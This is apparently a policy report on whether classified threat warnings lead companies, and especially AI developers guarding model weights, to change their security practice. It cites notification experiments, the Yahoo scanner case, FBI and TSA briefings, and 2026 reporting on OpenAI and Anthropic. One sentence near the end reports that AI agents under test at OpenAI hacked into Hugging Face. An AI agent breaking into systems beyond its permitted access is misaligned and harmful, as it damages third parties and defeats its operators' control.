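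### Security rules without explanations

Adams and Sasse, in *Users Are Not the Enemy* (1999), studied how employees treat passwords when security departments tell them little. They collected 139 answers to a web questionnaire, about half from one technology company and the rest from organisations around the world. They then interviewed 30 people at that company and a construction company. They drew their categories from the answers instead of testing a hypothesis.

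Many people who answered the questionnaire obeyed password rules in ways that defeated the rules' purpose. Half wrote their passwords down in some form, and half used linked passwords, such as name1, name2 and name3. One employee said he wrote his password down because he had to change it every month.

The security departments had taken the need-to-know principle from the military and explained few of the threats, so employees guessed at them. One manager thought hacking wasn't a problem because he had never seen it happen. Many people considered personnel files sensitive but were less careful with customer databases and financial data. At the construction company, where security was poor and the threats were easy to see, people took exemplary care of their own passwords. Adams and Sasse concluded that most people behave securely when they see a need to, and that companies should abandon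 need-to-know.

The study relied on self-reported habits and had no comparison group that received explanations, so the lack of explanations may have mattered less than the number of passwords people had to remember. A security department can also choose to be less secretive, whereas the chief in the Ohio example is legally bound to secrecy.

The company can still avoid some of these problems, for example by having a machine generate the new credentials so that nobody can choose a password like name2. Adams and Sasse also described an effect that is harder to prevent. People who work around one rule they consider pointless come to think less of the company's security as a whole. They may then ignore the next order as well.

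### Experiments that varied the detail in a warning

Researchers have run controlled experiments in which they find faults in websites and networks, send different messages to different groups of owners, and record who makes repairs. None of these experiments tested classified warnings or orders from an employer to its own engineers.

In *Do Malware Reports Expedite Cleanup?*, Vasek and Moore (2012) compared detailed notices with minimal notices and no notice. They used malware reports that the public submitted over two months in 2011.

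Li, Durumeric and colleagues (2016), in *You've Got Vulnerability*, contacted network operators about three kinds of fault. For one, a firewall error, they wrote three versions of the email and sent each to about 630 operators. The short version described the fault and its possible impact. The second added a link to more information, and the long version explained in the email itself how the researchers had found the fault and how to repair it.

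For *Didn't You Hear Me?*, Stock, Pellegrino and colleagues tested messages to the owners of more than 24,000 websites in early 2017. Some sites had left a Git repository, which holds a site's source code and its history, open to the public. Others ran an outdated version of WordPress, a program for managing websites. Most owners received a message that named the fault and told them how to get a technical report. A smaller group, including the owners of 367 sites with exposed repositories, received a friendly note that mentioned an unspecified security problem and asked whom to contact about it.

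| Share that made repairs | More detail | Less detail | No notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vasek and Moore: infected websites, after 16 days | 62% | About the same as no notice | 45% |
| Li and colleagues: operators with firewall errors, after 2 days | 9.8% | About 6% | Lower |
| Stock and colleagues: exposed repositories, after 6 weeks | 22.5% to 25.8% | 20.4% | 13.0% |
| Stock and colleagues: outdated WordPress, after 6 weeks | 15.8% to 17.7% | 15.9% | 14.2% |

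Detail made a large difference in the first experiment and a smaller one, if any, in the others. Li and colleagues found a gap between long and short messages, but it narrowed over time and was not statistically significant. Stock and colleagues found no message that did significantly better than all the others. Their friendly note also differed in tone and required a reply, so it didn't test the effect of detail alone.

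Even the shortest of these messages gave a reason, because it told the recipient that something was wrong. The short message from Li and colleagues explained the risk but left out the repair steps, whereas the chief has to give the steps without explaining the risk. The experiments therefore support giving engineers thorough technical instructions, but they don't show how much worse engineers work when they aren't given a reason.

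Replies that Li and colleagues received from operators suggest that engineers will ask questions. Of the 23 operators who wrote back for more information, 15 had received a short message without a link and only three had received a long one.

The repair rates themselves are a poor guide to what would happen inside a company. The best message that Li and colleagues sent led at most 18% of operators to repair anything within two weeks. *Effective Notification Campaigns on the Web* (2020), a trial on 4,754 websites, lists three problems with earlier campaigns: researchers couldn't reach the right people, recipients didn't trust the messages, and the faults seemed unimportant. *Vulnerability Disclosure or Notification?* (2025) reports that reliable contacts were still hard to find. The first two problems should mostly disappear inside a company, because the chief knows the engineers by name and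 can check their work the next morning. The third could get worse, because the chief can't tell them why this repair matters more than their other work.

A respected sender may not make up for missing information. *Understanding the role of sender reputation in abuse reporting and cleanup* compared reports about infected websites sent from an individual, a university and an established anti-malware organisation. It found that detailed reports increased cleanup, but found no evidence that the sender's reputation did. However, the recipients didn't work for any of the senders. Engineers who have worked with the chief for years have much more experience on which to judge the chief's reliability.

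Giving people the reason doesn't guarantee a repair either. Of the WordPress site owners who opened the full report from Stock and colleagues, about 36% fixed the fault. The researchers later wrote to 360 who had not, and received 15 replies. Six owners thought the repair was unnecessary, one had forgotten, and others gave reasons such as the risk of breaking add-ons.

Urgency also fades quickly. By the fifth day, the operators whom Li and colleagues had told about the firewall error were making new repairs no faster than those who had heard nothing. A second message didn't help. If some engineers haven't finished by the deadline, the chief should see them in person instead of sending another reminder.

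### The Yahoo email scanner

In 2015 Yahoo's security team found a program that some of the company's own engineers had secretly installed, and thought hackers had put it there. The program was a response to a government surveillance demand, not an intrusion warning, but the case shows that security staff can mistake a change for an attack when executives hide it from them.

According to Reuters' *Yahoo Has Reportedly Been Spying on Hundreds of Millions of Its Mail* (2016), Yahoo's lawyers received a classified directive to search all incoming email for a particular set of characters. Chief executive Marissa Mayer and other executives decided to comply, partly because they expected to lose in court. Yahoo had unsuccessfully challenged an earlier demand in 2007. Without involving the security team, Mayer and general counsel Ron Bell asked the email engineers to write a program that would copy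 matching messages and store them for remote retrieval.

The security team found the program in May 2015, within weeks of its installation. Three former employees told Reuters that it was attached to the kernel, the core of the operating system, far below the software that sorted mail (Reuters, *U.S. Pressed to Disclose Secret Court's Order on Yahoo Email Search*, 2016). That made it hard to detect and understand. It looked like a rootkit, software that gives an intruder hidden control of a machine. Suspecting an intruder was reasonable, as Yahoo later disclosed that state-sponsored hackers had got into 500 million accounts in 2014.

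In The Intercept's *Ex-Yahoo Employee* (2016), a former employee said the team would usually open a ticket and give the group responsible, in this case the email engineers, 24 to 48 hours to fix the problem. The former employee later looked for the ticket, couldn't find it and assumed someone had deleted it. A source told Motherboard that the head of security, Alex Stamos, spoke to management after learning that the company had installed the program on purpose. The company then closed the ticket so quickly that most of the team never found out. Some members learned the truth months after the installation, too late to change the program.

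Stamos left in June 2015. According to Reuters' sources, he told his staff that Mayer had left him out of a decision that hurt users' security, and that a programming flaw could have let hackers read the stored emails. The Intercept's source blamed the poor installation on the lack of a security review.

Intelligence officials, however, told Reuters that Yahoo only had to modify its existing filters for spam or child pornography. But the child pornography filters checked images and video, not text, and many employees could see how the spam filters worked. The former employees who spoke to The Intercept and Motherboard argued that the security team wouldn't have mistaken a small change to a filter for an intrusion.

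Yahoo first said only that it was a law-abiding company and complied with American law. It then called the Reuters article "misleading" and said, "The mail scanning described in the article does not exist on our systems." Fortune (2016) reported that critics pointed out Yahoo had not called the report false. The present tense also left open the possibility that the scanning had stopped. ABA Journal reported that unnamed sources told the New York Times that the scanning had stopped and that the court order barred Yahoo from disclosing the program. Yahoo may therefore have been unable to correct the story even where it was wrong. The detailed accounts come from anonymous former employees, and different outlets may have spoken to some of the same people.

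If those accounts are right, the email engineers obeyed but did the work badly, and the program survived only because management stopped the security team from removing it.

### Keeping the reason secret but not the repair

The engineers in the Ohio example will know about every change they make, unlike Yahoo's security team, which didn't know that the company itself had made the change. The engineers will lack only the reason, so they can review one another's work, test it and recognise it later. The chief should protect this advantage by putting each repair through the company's normal review.

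A repair also reduces access to the system, whereas Yahoo's program created a new way to reach users' email. A mistake in a repair can still lock out legitimate users or break a backup, but people usually notice such mistakes quickly. Stamos objected to the harm to users as well as to his exclusion, so his resignation doesn't show that security staff will leave whenever someone keeps a secret from them.

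Some defensive measures have to stay hidden, such as a sensor that watches the intruder or monitors a suspected engineer. Anyone who finds the sensor may mistake it for part of an intrusion and remove it, or announce it in company chat. At least one experienced engineer who didn't build the sensor should review it before it is installed. That engineer has to know what the sensor does, but not necessarily why the company wants it.

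The chief should also decide in advance who will answer an engineer who finds the sensor. That person could say that the company installed it and that a named colleague has reviewed it. Quietly deleting the engineer's ticket would be worse, because the security team would learn that serious alarms can disappear, and the next alarm might be about a real intruder.

### Mistakes an engineer may make without the reason

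Even when the engineers know exactly what they are changing, not knowing the reason can lead them to undo the repair or destroy evidence:

- **Wiping evidence.** After moving the store to new machines, an engineer short of storage erases the old disks. If the purpose was to replace ageing equipment, this is good housekeeping. If a thief used those machines, it may destroy the only record of what he took.
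- **Restoring the way in.** A nightly backup fails because it still uses the old password for backup-07. The engineer on duty turns the old account back on, intending to fix the program later. That would let the thief back in.
- **Granting an exception.** A team asks to send files to an outside server that isn't on the approved list. The request looks harmless to someone who thinks the list exists to keep records tidy.
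- **Stopping too soon.** An engineer searching the logs finds the researcher's forgotten test server, assumes that this is what the chief was worried about, and closes the search.

Precise instructions can prevent some of these mistakes. A pharmacist can tell a patient to take a tablet with food without explaining the chemistry, and an order to keep a disk can be just as clear. The instructions have to cover both the main task and what happens after it.

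| Task | Instruction that could replace the reason | Judgement still needed |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the old machines | "Don't erase or reuse any of the 60 disks until the security chief agrees in writing." | Almost none |
| Replace credentials | "Generate each new credential by machine and confirm that the old one fails. If a program breaks, give it a new credential." | Some, to find every program that uses the old one |
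| Limit outside connections | "Allow only the listed addresses, and confirm that a transfer to any other address fails." | Some, to decide which connections the store needs |
| Consider an exception | "Send every request to the security chief." | A lot, but the chief supplies it |
| Search the logs | "Add up transfers by destination and explain every one." | A lot, throughout the search |

Another engineer can check the results of the first three tasks without knowing why they were ordered, for example by testing whether the old password still works. But when engineers search for signs of an intrusion, they have to decide what looks suspicious and when they have looked hard enough, because no instruction can list everything an intruder might have done.

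Sending exceptions to the chief could also reveal something about the warning. If the chief approves most requests but refuses every one involving a backup account, the engineers may work out which part of the system the warning concerns. A fixed rule would reveal less. For example, the company could refuse all exceptions for the first two weeks and make any later ones expire after seven days, though some harmless work would have to wait.

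Instructions that must hide the target also become longer and more general. Internet providers have a similar problem when they know that a customer has an infected device but not which one. They can only send generic advice covering every kind of device, which causes serious usability problems, according to *User compliance and remediation success after IoT malware notifications*. Engineers are more skilled than the average customer, but they too may skip steps that seem unrelated to their own machines.

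The chief can give engineers part of the reason by using the sentence agreed with the officials, that the company assumes somebody may already have a password. This explains why the old credentials must stay cancelled and why the old disks may matter. The sentence should appear in the instructions as well as in the chief's answers to questions.

### Whether "tenting" has prepared staff

Some AI companies already restrict what employees may know about one another's projects. OpenAI calls its version "information tenting". Wilkins's *Increasingly Paranoid OpenAI Has Installed Fingerprint Scanners and Airgapped Systems* summarises a Financial Times report that the company had limited how many employees could access sensitive information and where they could discuss it. Outside connections from its computers also required approval.

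An engineer who already needs approval to connect to an outside server would probably see an approved list for the weight store as a small extension of that policy. Employees may also be used to vague explanations. Wilkins couldn't tell whether OpenAI was responding mainly to foreign spying, closer ties with the military or Meta's attempts to hire its staff.

But Wilkins doesn't report how employees reacted, and employees who are used to tenting may still argue about an order to make a repair. They can comply with tenting by staying out of a room or not asking about a project. The chief's order requires engineers to change systems they are responsible for, and perhaps to interrupt a training run while competitors continue theirs.

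Tenting could even make the work harder, because a team that doesn't know what another team's programs do can't predict which of them will stop working when the old credentials expire. The chief would need an engineer from each closed-off project to check the plan before 25 April. Those engineers could do this without learning about the warning or each other's projects.

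## What other industries did with classified warnings

The Ohio company is invented, so its repair can't show what real companies do after a classified briefing. Banks, energy companies and pipeline operators have received briefings based on intelligence, and officials later described some of the results. None of these cases concerns stolen files, but the companies faced a similar difficulty because a few people heard the warning and many others had to carry out the response.

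### Four possible outcomes

An agency can easily count the people who attended a briefing, but attendance is weak evidence of better security. A briefing can have four outcomes:

| Outcome | Evidence for it | In the Ohio example |
|---|---|---|
| Informed | Someone at the company heard the warning | The security chief attends the briefing on 14 April |
| Single fix | The company repaired the problem that the warning described | Engineers cancel the password for backup-07 |
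| Lasting change | The company still works differently a year later | Engineers replace credentials several times a year and always keep a year of logs |
| Compelled | A law, regulator or customer required the change | A regulator limits where any developer's weight store may send data |

A company can reach more than one of these outcomes, since a change that a regulator compels may also last. The one-year mark is arbitrary, but it separates a new habit from a burst of activity after a frightening meeting. A single fix isn't necessarily a poor result, since it may be all the agency wants when a thief is already copying files.

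### Banks under attack in 2012 and 2013

In a distributed denial-of-service attack, thousands of computers send a website so much traffic that real customers can't get through. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York reported in *Manhattan U.S. Attorney Announces Charges Against Seven Iranians* that such attacks hit 46 major companies, mostly American financial firms, between late 2011 and mid-2013. From September 2012 they came almost every week, between Tuesday and Thursday, during business hours. They cut hundreds of thousands of customers off from their accounts and cost the banks tens of millions of dollars. Prosecutors alleged that the seven men charged worked for two companies sponsored by Iran's Revolutionary Guard.

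The banks therefore knew about the attacks long before anyone briefed them, but the FBI could tell them who was responsible. It gave bank staff clearances that lasted one day, a very short form of temporary read-in, and brought them to its field offices for a classified video conference. Carrier Management (2013), which ran a Reuters report, quotes the FBI's Richard McFeely as saying that the staff learned "who was behind the keyboards", though he wouldn't tell reporters who that was.

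Officials gave different figures for the audience at the first briefing. In *Cybersecurity* (2014), his testimony as head of the FBI's cyber division, Demarest dated the briefing to 19 March 2013 and put the audience at more than 300 chief information security officers in 33 field offices. In *Cybersecurity* (2013), testimony to another Senate committee, McFeely mentioned executives from more than 40 banks. The Reuters report placed the event in April, at more than 40 field offices. If all 300 officers came from 40 banks, each bank sent seven or eight, so the officials may have been describing different meetings. The FBI held about 36 classified briefings on the attacks between March 2013 and July 2014.

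Whichever count is right, the FBI briefed a large part of an industry without waiting months for ordinary clearances. Warning three people at an AI developer would be a much smaller job.

None of these accounts explains what the bank staff could repeat to colleagues. Demarest said only that the briefings gave them the context of the threat and let them compare defences with other banks. The details engineers could use came separately, in bulletins from the FBI and the Department of Homeland Security that listed the internet addresses of computers taking part in the attacks. The two agencies also sent such lists to more than 130 countries, so they can't have considered the addresses very secret.

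McFeely testified that the agencies had been releasing lists of addresses since October 2012, about a month after the attacks became almost weekly and five months before the first classified briefing. By June 2013 they had released nearly 168,000 addresses.

A bank can use a list of the attacking computers to block their traffic, and Demarest said that the banks did so. Other countries used the list to find and clean infected machines, which left the attackers with fewer of them. But in May 2013, about two months after the first briefing, *FBI Briefs Bank Executives On DDoS Attack Campaign* (Schwartz, 2013) reported that the banks still couldn't fully block the attacks despite spending millions of dollars. One reason was that the attackers had thousands of badly secured websites to take over.

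According to the indictment, the campaign ended soon after the briefing, but the timing alone doesn't show that the briefing stopped it. The lists of addresses and the banks' own spending may also have helped, or the attackers may have stopped for their own reasons.

The banks fixed the problem after they were informed. The lists contributed most to the fix, because engineers could have used them without the classified briefing. The briefing may have given executives a stronger reason to spend money, but a bank whose website failed every week already had a good reason to do so.

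Evidence of lasting change is easier to find in government than at the banks. Representatives of 145 financial institutions attended further classified briefings on other threats in March, April and July 2014. Between April 2013 and July 2014, the FBI sent 34 FLASH bulletins, about 20 of them on threats to the financial sector. The Treasury now has the office, described earlier, that rewrites intelligence for banks. These steps should make it easier for a bank to act on the next warning, but they don't show that any bank changed its own routine.

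### The FBI's case against Kaspersky in 2017

Kaspersky Lab is a Moscow-based company that makes security software. Such software can usually read most of the files on the machine it protects, so a foreign intelligence service that controlled the supplier could use it to spy on customers. In 2017 the FBI set out to persuade American companies to stop using Kaspersky's products.

CyberScoop's *FBI pushes private sector to cut ties with Kaspersky* describes the campaign, relying on unnamed current and former officials. The FBI's counterintelligence staff began the briefings at the start of the year with energy companies and others that use computers to control industrial machinery. They also briefed large technology companies that had partnerships with Kaspersky. The FBI wanted the companies to remove Kaspersky's software as soon as possible, or at least to keep it out of new products.

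The FBI gave the companies an overview of its assessment, including what American intelligence agencies believed about Kaspersky's ties to Russian intelligence. It also made specific accusations, for example that Kaspersky had faked malicious software. Kaspersky denied helping any government spy and blamed the story about faked software on disgruntled former employees.

CyberScoop doesn't report whether the briefings were classified or what the companies could repeat, so the case is weaker evidence about classified warnings than the bank briefings. But it does show how companies responded when officials asked them to act on intelligence they couldn't check for themselves.

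By August, several of the industrial companies had quietly followed the FBI's advice, for example by signing contracts with Kaspersky's competitors. The big technology companies were less receptive. A government official said the industrial companies cooperated because they felt exceptional urgency. Hackers had repeatedly attacked Ukraine's electricity grid, so an American power company could easily imagine itself as the next victim.

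The difficulty of switching may explain the difference between the two industries as much as urgency does. A power company that uses Kaspersky's software can buy another product when the contract ends, but a technology company that has built the software into its routers may have to redesign them, break an agreement and explain the change to its customers. Its engineers may also have wanted technical proof first. CyberScoop doesn't say how many companies the FBI briefed or how many switched, so its account doesn't show how large the difference was.

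The companies that switched suppliers had an advantage over the security chief in Ohio because such changes are routine. A purchasing department could sign the new contract without asking about intelligence, and an outsider could learn little from the switch.

So some companies replaced the software within about seven months, and the change probably lasted, because replacing security software across a company is too much trouble to do often. Others did little after being warned. Public pressure was also growing. In early July the General Services Administration, which handles purchasing for much of the government, removed Kaspersky from a list of approved vendors, and some members of Congress wanted to ban the Pentagon from using its products. A company that switched in August may have been responding to the news as well as to the FBI.

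### Pipeline operators and the rules of 2021

More than 3,000 private companies own or operate American pipelines for natural gas and hazardous liquids. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) is responsible for pipeline security. Before May 2021 it relied on voluntary guidelines and on reviews of the companies' security, according to the Government Accountability Office's testimony *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2021). TSA's ways of working with the industry included classified briefings, which were meant to make companies more aware of threats, according to *Pipeline Cybersecurity* (2021), testimony Pekoske gave as head of the agency.

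On 7 May 2021, Colonial Pipeline halted its operations because of ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. The shutdown disrupted fuel supplies along the East Coast. In CSIS's *The Biden Administration’s Cyber Plans for Critical Infrastructure*, a discussion held two years later, Pekoske recalled that one of the first questions was how often ransomware hit pipeline companies. TSA didn't know, because the companies had no duty to report attacks. This also meant that, after years of guidelines, reviews and briefings, the agency couldn't measure the effect of its warnings.

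TSA then used its emergency powers to issue two binding directives. The first, issued in the same month as the attack, required critical pipeline operators to report incidents to CISA and name a cybersecurity coordinator officials could reach at any hour. Operators also had to compare their defences with the guidelines within 30 days and plan how to close any gaps. The second, issued on 19 July, required specific protections against ransomware and other known threats, a recovery plan and a review of each company's network design, as TSA (2021) announced. It covered fewer than 100 companies, which TSA chose because the fuel supply depended on them most.

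Pekoske reported that every company covered by the first directive had complied by 27 July. They complied quickly, but appointing a coordinator and completing a self-assessment are easier than rebuilding a network.

Before the directives came out, the White House offered the chief executives of the companies concerned a Top Secret briefing on the threat. Pekoske told CSIS that this was among the most important steps the government took. He said the executives didn't need to understand the technology, but they did need to understand the threat and what the attackers intended, so they would know why their technical staff were about to ask for so much. He said the executives knew the directives were coming and why.

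The security chief in Ohio, by contrast, has to persuade a chief executive who can't be told the secret. Pekoske didn't say what the executives could repeat, but they had little need to repeat anything, because their engineers had a directive to follow and the Colonial shutdown had already given everyone a public reason to act.

Anne Neuberger, the White House official who arranged the briefing, later said the government had learned from the pipeline directives that it needed to work with companies and let them provide input through classified briefings (Inside Cybersecurity, *NSC's Neuberger*, 2024). Her emphasis is different, but both accounts could be accurate if the early briefings mainly explained the coming rules and later ones gave companies more chance to influence them.

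The companies certainly had objections. Pekoske recalled them asking whether TSA wanted them to give up practices that they thought worked well, and warning of heavy costs. Within a year, TSA had replaced its detailed instructions with four results that each company had to achieve:

- separating office networks from the systems that run the pipeline;
- controlling access to critical systems;
- monitoring those systems continuously;
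- updating software according to a plan that puts the most urgent updates first.

Each company now proposes its own way of achieving these results, and TSA approves the plan and checks whether it works. TSA's *SD Pipeline-2021-02E* renewed the rules, with revisions, in July 2024.

The pipeline companies are the clearest case of compulsion, and the rules have lasted for years. Pekoske said the companies had invested a lot of money and were better protected as a result, though he was describing his own agency's programme. Nobody can tell how much the Top Secret briefing contributed, because the executives heard it at about the same time as a fuel shortage and a legal order. It probably reduced resistance, but it's much less likely that it would have produced the same changes by itself, since earlier classified briefings apparently hadn't.

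Neuberger told CSIS that the Colonial attack and sensitive intelligence about foreign states' threats to pipelines had together made it possible for the government to use the emergency powers. A classified warning that leads a regulator to act can therefore change a company's practice even if nobody at the company hears it.

The government later used briefings this way in other industries. Industrial Cyber's *Biden administration plans classified cybersecurity briefings with executives from aviation sector* reports that officials briefed railway executives first and planned a briefing for aviation executives in September 2022. Neuberger hoped for a "reasonable compromise once everyone is working off the same intelligence". Airlines and airports received binding directives the following March. Again, the rules came too soon after the briefing for anyone to see what the companies would have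 done without them.

Regular classified briefings haven't removed the need for information that uncleared staff can use. Minutes published by TSA (2024) mention quarterly classified briefings for railways, pipelines and other surface transport. They also record that the group set up to share threat information with those industries was still pressing for more unclassified material.

### What the audits found

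Government auditors have often examined whether threat information reaches companies and what gets in the way, but they have seldom examined what companies do with it.

In 2010 GAO surveyed 56 industry representatives from banking, communications, defence, energy and information technology. Only 27%, or about 15 people, said the government was giving them timely and actionable threat information to a great or moderate extent, according to Route Fifty's *Government, industry fall short in sharing cyber threat data*. Industry officials also complained that they lacked clearances, access to classified information and a secure way to share it. The question covered all kinds of threat information, so secrecy alone can't explain the low score.

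Officials and companies complained about each other. Officials who worked with the information technology industry, the closest of the five to AI, said it provided only one of the ten services they expected. Some companies in the survey's industries also didn't want to give the government proprietary information because they worried it could become public.

GAO used a different method for *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2023). It interviewed 14 federal agencies and seven outside bodies, including councils of infrastructure companies and centres that share threat information within an industry. The auditors asked open-ended questions about what helped and what hindered sharing, sorted the answers into groups and reported the difficulties that at least seven of the 21 had raised:

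| Difficulty | Number naming it, out of 21 |
|---|---|
| Limited sharing of classified or sensitive information | 13 |
| Limited funding and resources | 13 |
| Lack of timely sharing | 10 |
| Limited voluntary sharing | 9 |
| Lack of actionable information | 9 |
| Limited relationships | 8 |

These numbers are probably too low, because the questions were open-ended and a body might have had a problem without thinking to mention it. Only seven of the 21 bodies were outside the federal government, so at least six of the 13 that named classified information as a difficulty were federal agencies, not companies wanting to know more.

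One outside body told GAO that the FBI had briefed it on a threat about five months after the threat was identified. This is a single case and may not be typical. In the Ohio example, a five-month delay after the foreign officer's note of 2 April would have meant that the security chief heard about the planned second theft in September, months too late.

The two audits don't show whether sharing improved between 2010 and 2023, because GAO questioned different people and counted different things in each. Of the 14 agencies in the later audit, 13 had begun to address the difficulties, but all 14 acknowledged that they hadn't fully resolved them.

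The government's own inspectors were more positive. The *Joint Report on the Implementation of the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act* (2023), from the Office of the Inspector General of the Intelligence Community, combines assessments by the inspectors general of seven departments and agencies of their own organisations' work in 2021 and 2022. It concludes that sharing had improved and was generally timely and adequate, and that agencies had authorised private-sector clearances as needed. It makes no recommendations.

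That is hard to reconcile with the complaints about timeliness that ten bodies made to GAO in the same year. The inspectors checked whether agencies had carried out a law, while GAO also asked the bodies that were supposed to benefit. A report that an agency sends promptly under its own procedures can still arrive too late for the company that needs it.

CyberScoop's *Age-old problems to sharing cyber threat info remain, IG report finds* summarises the obstacles the inspectors listed. Officials at the Pentagon, the Treasury and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence said agencies classified too much. Justice Department and Pentagon officials said some organisations held information back because releasing it could endanger current operations.

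Federal departments have faced two other obstacles that the security chief in Ohio would recognize. Officials at the departments of Commerce, Justice and Defense said they couldn't use some information from classified sources to protect unclassified systems because they had no means of transferring it to them. Justice Department officials also said they had lacked the right facility clearance to receive some information. Since these problems arise even in a federal department with thousands of cleared employees, a company with 20 shouldn't expect to avoid them by clearing a few more people.

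Technical solutions have come slowly. The intelligence agencies introduced a system for exchanging indicators at the Top Secret level in April 2017, according to the inspectors' report. They added an unclassified version in January 2020.

### Why so little is known

McFeely told senators in June 2013 that, over the previous year, the FBI had taken part in classified briefings for companies and other infrastructure representatives "on nearly a daily basis". That implies a couple of hundred briefings, and the public knows the results of very few. The known cases are also unusual because they drew public attention. Bank customers could see that the websites were down, newspapers covered the accusations against Kaspersky, and drivers queued for petrol after the Colonial shutdown. A warning about a secret theft would not draw that attention, so the company would face less outside pressure to act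 on it.

Some successes and some failures must have stayed secret, so the public record could look either better or worse than the full one. If NSA helped a company remove a foreign intruder last year, neither has much reason to announce it, because the company would be admitting to a break-in and NSA might expose its source. A company that heard a warning and did nothing wouldn't want its customers to find out, and an agency wouldn't want to publicize a briefing that persuaded no one.

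A more serious problem is that none of the officials who described the bank, Kaspersky or pipeline briefings compared the companies they had briefed with similar ones they hadn't. The researchers who tested notices to website owners did make such a comparison. Without one, an agency may take credit for repairs the companies had already planned.

An agency could run an experiment on general briefings about a threat to a whole industry, though it could not decently leave a victim of theft uninformed for the sake of one. Suppose the FBI wanted to brief 100 companies about a weakness in a common type of router but had room for only 50 in the first month. It could choose the first 50 at random, then check before the second session how many companies in each half had replaced the router. If 30 of the first 50 had done so and 20 of the others, the briefing would have led to roughly ten extra replacements.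 Chance could account for part of a difference that small, so the FBI would have to repeat the experiment with other industries.

When the agency warns a single company, it could at least return after three months and after a year to record what has changed. This wouldn't show what the company would have done without the warning, but it would distinguish a one-time fix from a lasting change. The agency could keep the records classified and publish only the totals.

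In 2023 GAO recommended that the Office of the National Cyber Director, which coordinates federal cybersecurity policy, find ways to measure the results of its plans for sharing threat information. The office agreed that such measures were missing but disagreed with the recommendation. In December 2024, however, its officials described work to include such measures in a plan for fiscal 2026.

GAO also recommended that CISA assess whether agencies were using the right mix of methods for sharing information. In September 2025, CISA gave GAO agendas and notes from monthly classified briefings for infrastructure companies. GAO found no evidence that CISA had compared the briefings with its other methods, and left the recommendation open.

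## Whether such warnings can change practice at AI companies

Officials who brief an AI developer's security chief hope that the company will become harder to steal from. Whether it does depends on five premises:

1. The warning arrives while the company can still prevent some of the harm.
2. It reaches someone with authority over the systems that hold the weights.
3. That person can turn it into instructions that give away nothing secret.
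4. Engineers carry out the instructions properly.
5. The company keeps the changes when they slow down its next model.

A warning changes practice only if all five conditions hold. If each had an 80% chance of holding once the earlier ones had held, a warning would change practice about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). Nobody has measured the real probabilities, but warnings can fail more often than they succeed even when each condition looks likely to hold.

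### How secure the companies are now

RAND's five-level scale grades a company's security by the attackers it should stop:

| Level | Attackers it should stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets |
| 3 | Criminal gangs and insiders |
| 4 | Ordinary operations by the most capable states |
| 5 | Those states' highest-priority operations |

Level 1 consists of basic, ready-made measures, while level 5 requires advanced isolation of networks. Attackers differ greatly in skill. In an example from RAND (2024), an amateur might have less than a 20% chance of finding and exploiting an existing flaw in the software around a model, while the most capable state might have more than an 80% chance.

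On 4 December 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below level 3. According to Daily Sabah, the report relied on two people familiar with the matter, and Reuters could not verify it. Some of the evidence is on the record, however. Brianna Rosen, the former White House official, told the Financial Times that neither company was fully at level 3. According to Gupta, Anthropic had acknowledged in an August risk report that its protections weren't sufficient against sophisticated insiders or against states using advanced methods. It added that it didn't believe any leading developer had reached the necessary level.

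In 2024 RAND urged developers to keep every copy of their model weights on a few monitored systems, give fewer people access to the weights, and hire outsiders to attack their defences as a real thief would. It judged most of its priority measures feasible within about a year. It thought that defences against the most capable states might take five years to develop, and that nobody could yet protect an internet-connected model from those states.

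Anthropic has since done some of this work. According to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, it has set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. The number fixed is hard to interpret because nobody knows how many remain.

OpenAI's staff began raising concerns about security before the company launched ChatGPT in late 2022. Five people familiar with the matter described those concerns to Reuters, in an article carried by The Indian Express. Some employees took them to the company's leaders and board, and concluded that management cared more about keeping pace with Google and Anthropic than about security. Will DePue, a researcher who resigned in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security".

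The same people said, for example, that OpenAI kept most of its code in one shared repository, so anyone who could read the code could see the details of many projects unrelated to their own work. They also said that employees often modified internal tools, including the closed environments where researchers test new models, and didn't always check the changes for security problems.

OpenAI replied that it invests heavily in defending itself against insiders, criminals and states. It said it now reviews its internal tools regularly and keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls. It also said the shared repository doesn't contain model weights or other critical model details.

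These accounts come mostly from unnamed people, and some describe practices the company has since changed. They are still relevant to a security chief who has heard a warning, because they describe the priorities of the managers who would have to approve an expensive repair.

### What has moved engineers to security work

In August 2026 Thibault Sottiaux, a senior executive who oversees product development at OpenAI, reassigned a quarter of its production engineers to improve its security infrastructure. Reuters attributed this to one person and did not report what prompted it. Either of two embarrassing break-ins in July could explain the reassignment, but the only evidence is the timing. In one, AI agents that OpenAI was testing hacked into the AI company Hugging Face. In the other, three researchers at the security firm Hacktron AI used an Anthropic model to break into OpenAI employees'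 ChatGPT accounts, and from there reached some internal systems, including the shared code repository.

By the end of November, Anthropic had moved dozens of technical employees to security, monitoring and other safety work, according to Mathur. Most of them came from the teams that train and run its models.

On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would begin training its next leading model in January instead of November. He also moved more than 100 additional employees to work on security and other safeguards. One purpose of the delay was to protect model weights from theft, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic is slowing AI development*. Amodei said he could extend the delay if he was not satisfied with progress by January (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*).

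Anthropic had suffered a public break-in about a month earlier. Cathedral Systems, a start-up, said it had reached internal chat channels where employees discussed sensitive details of models. Anthropic said the data included some business contacts and basic account records. But Amodei said the delay was not due to an incident or a credible concern that one had occurred.

A government warning that someone had copied the weights would be that kind of concern, so his statement suggests that no such warning caused the delay. The statement isn't conclusive, because a cleared security chief might have been forbidden to tell him about a warning.

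OpenAI's best-known spying case began with evidence that staff could see without a clearance, a recording device in an executive conference room. The company disclosed the discovery in October. Prosecutors allege that one of its engineers, a Saudi citizen with permanent residence in the United States, hid the recorder behind a television in late September. Mint's *AI national security threat* reports that investigators found similar parts at his home, and photographs that appeared to show him scouting other rooms. A court filing describes his regular contact with a Saudi royal who tried to recruit him for a new AI company.

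The engineer's lawyer called the allegations "wholly out of character". He pointed out that prosecutors had charged his client only under a federal law on recording, not with stealing trade secrets or acting as a foreign agent, according to a Wall Street Journal article in Mint.

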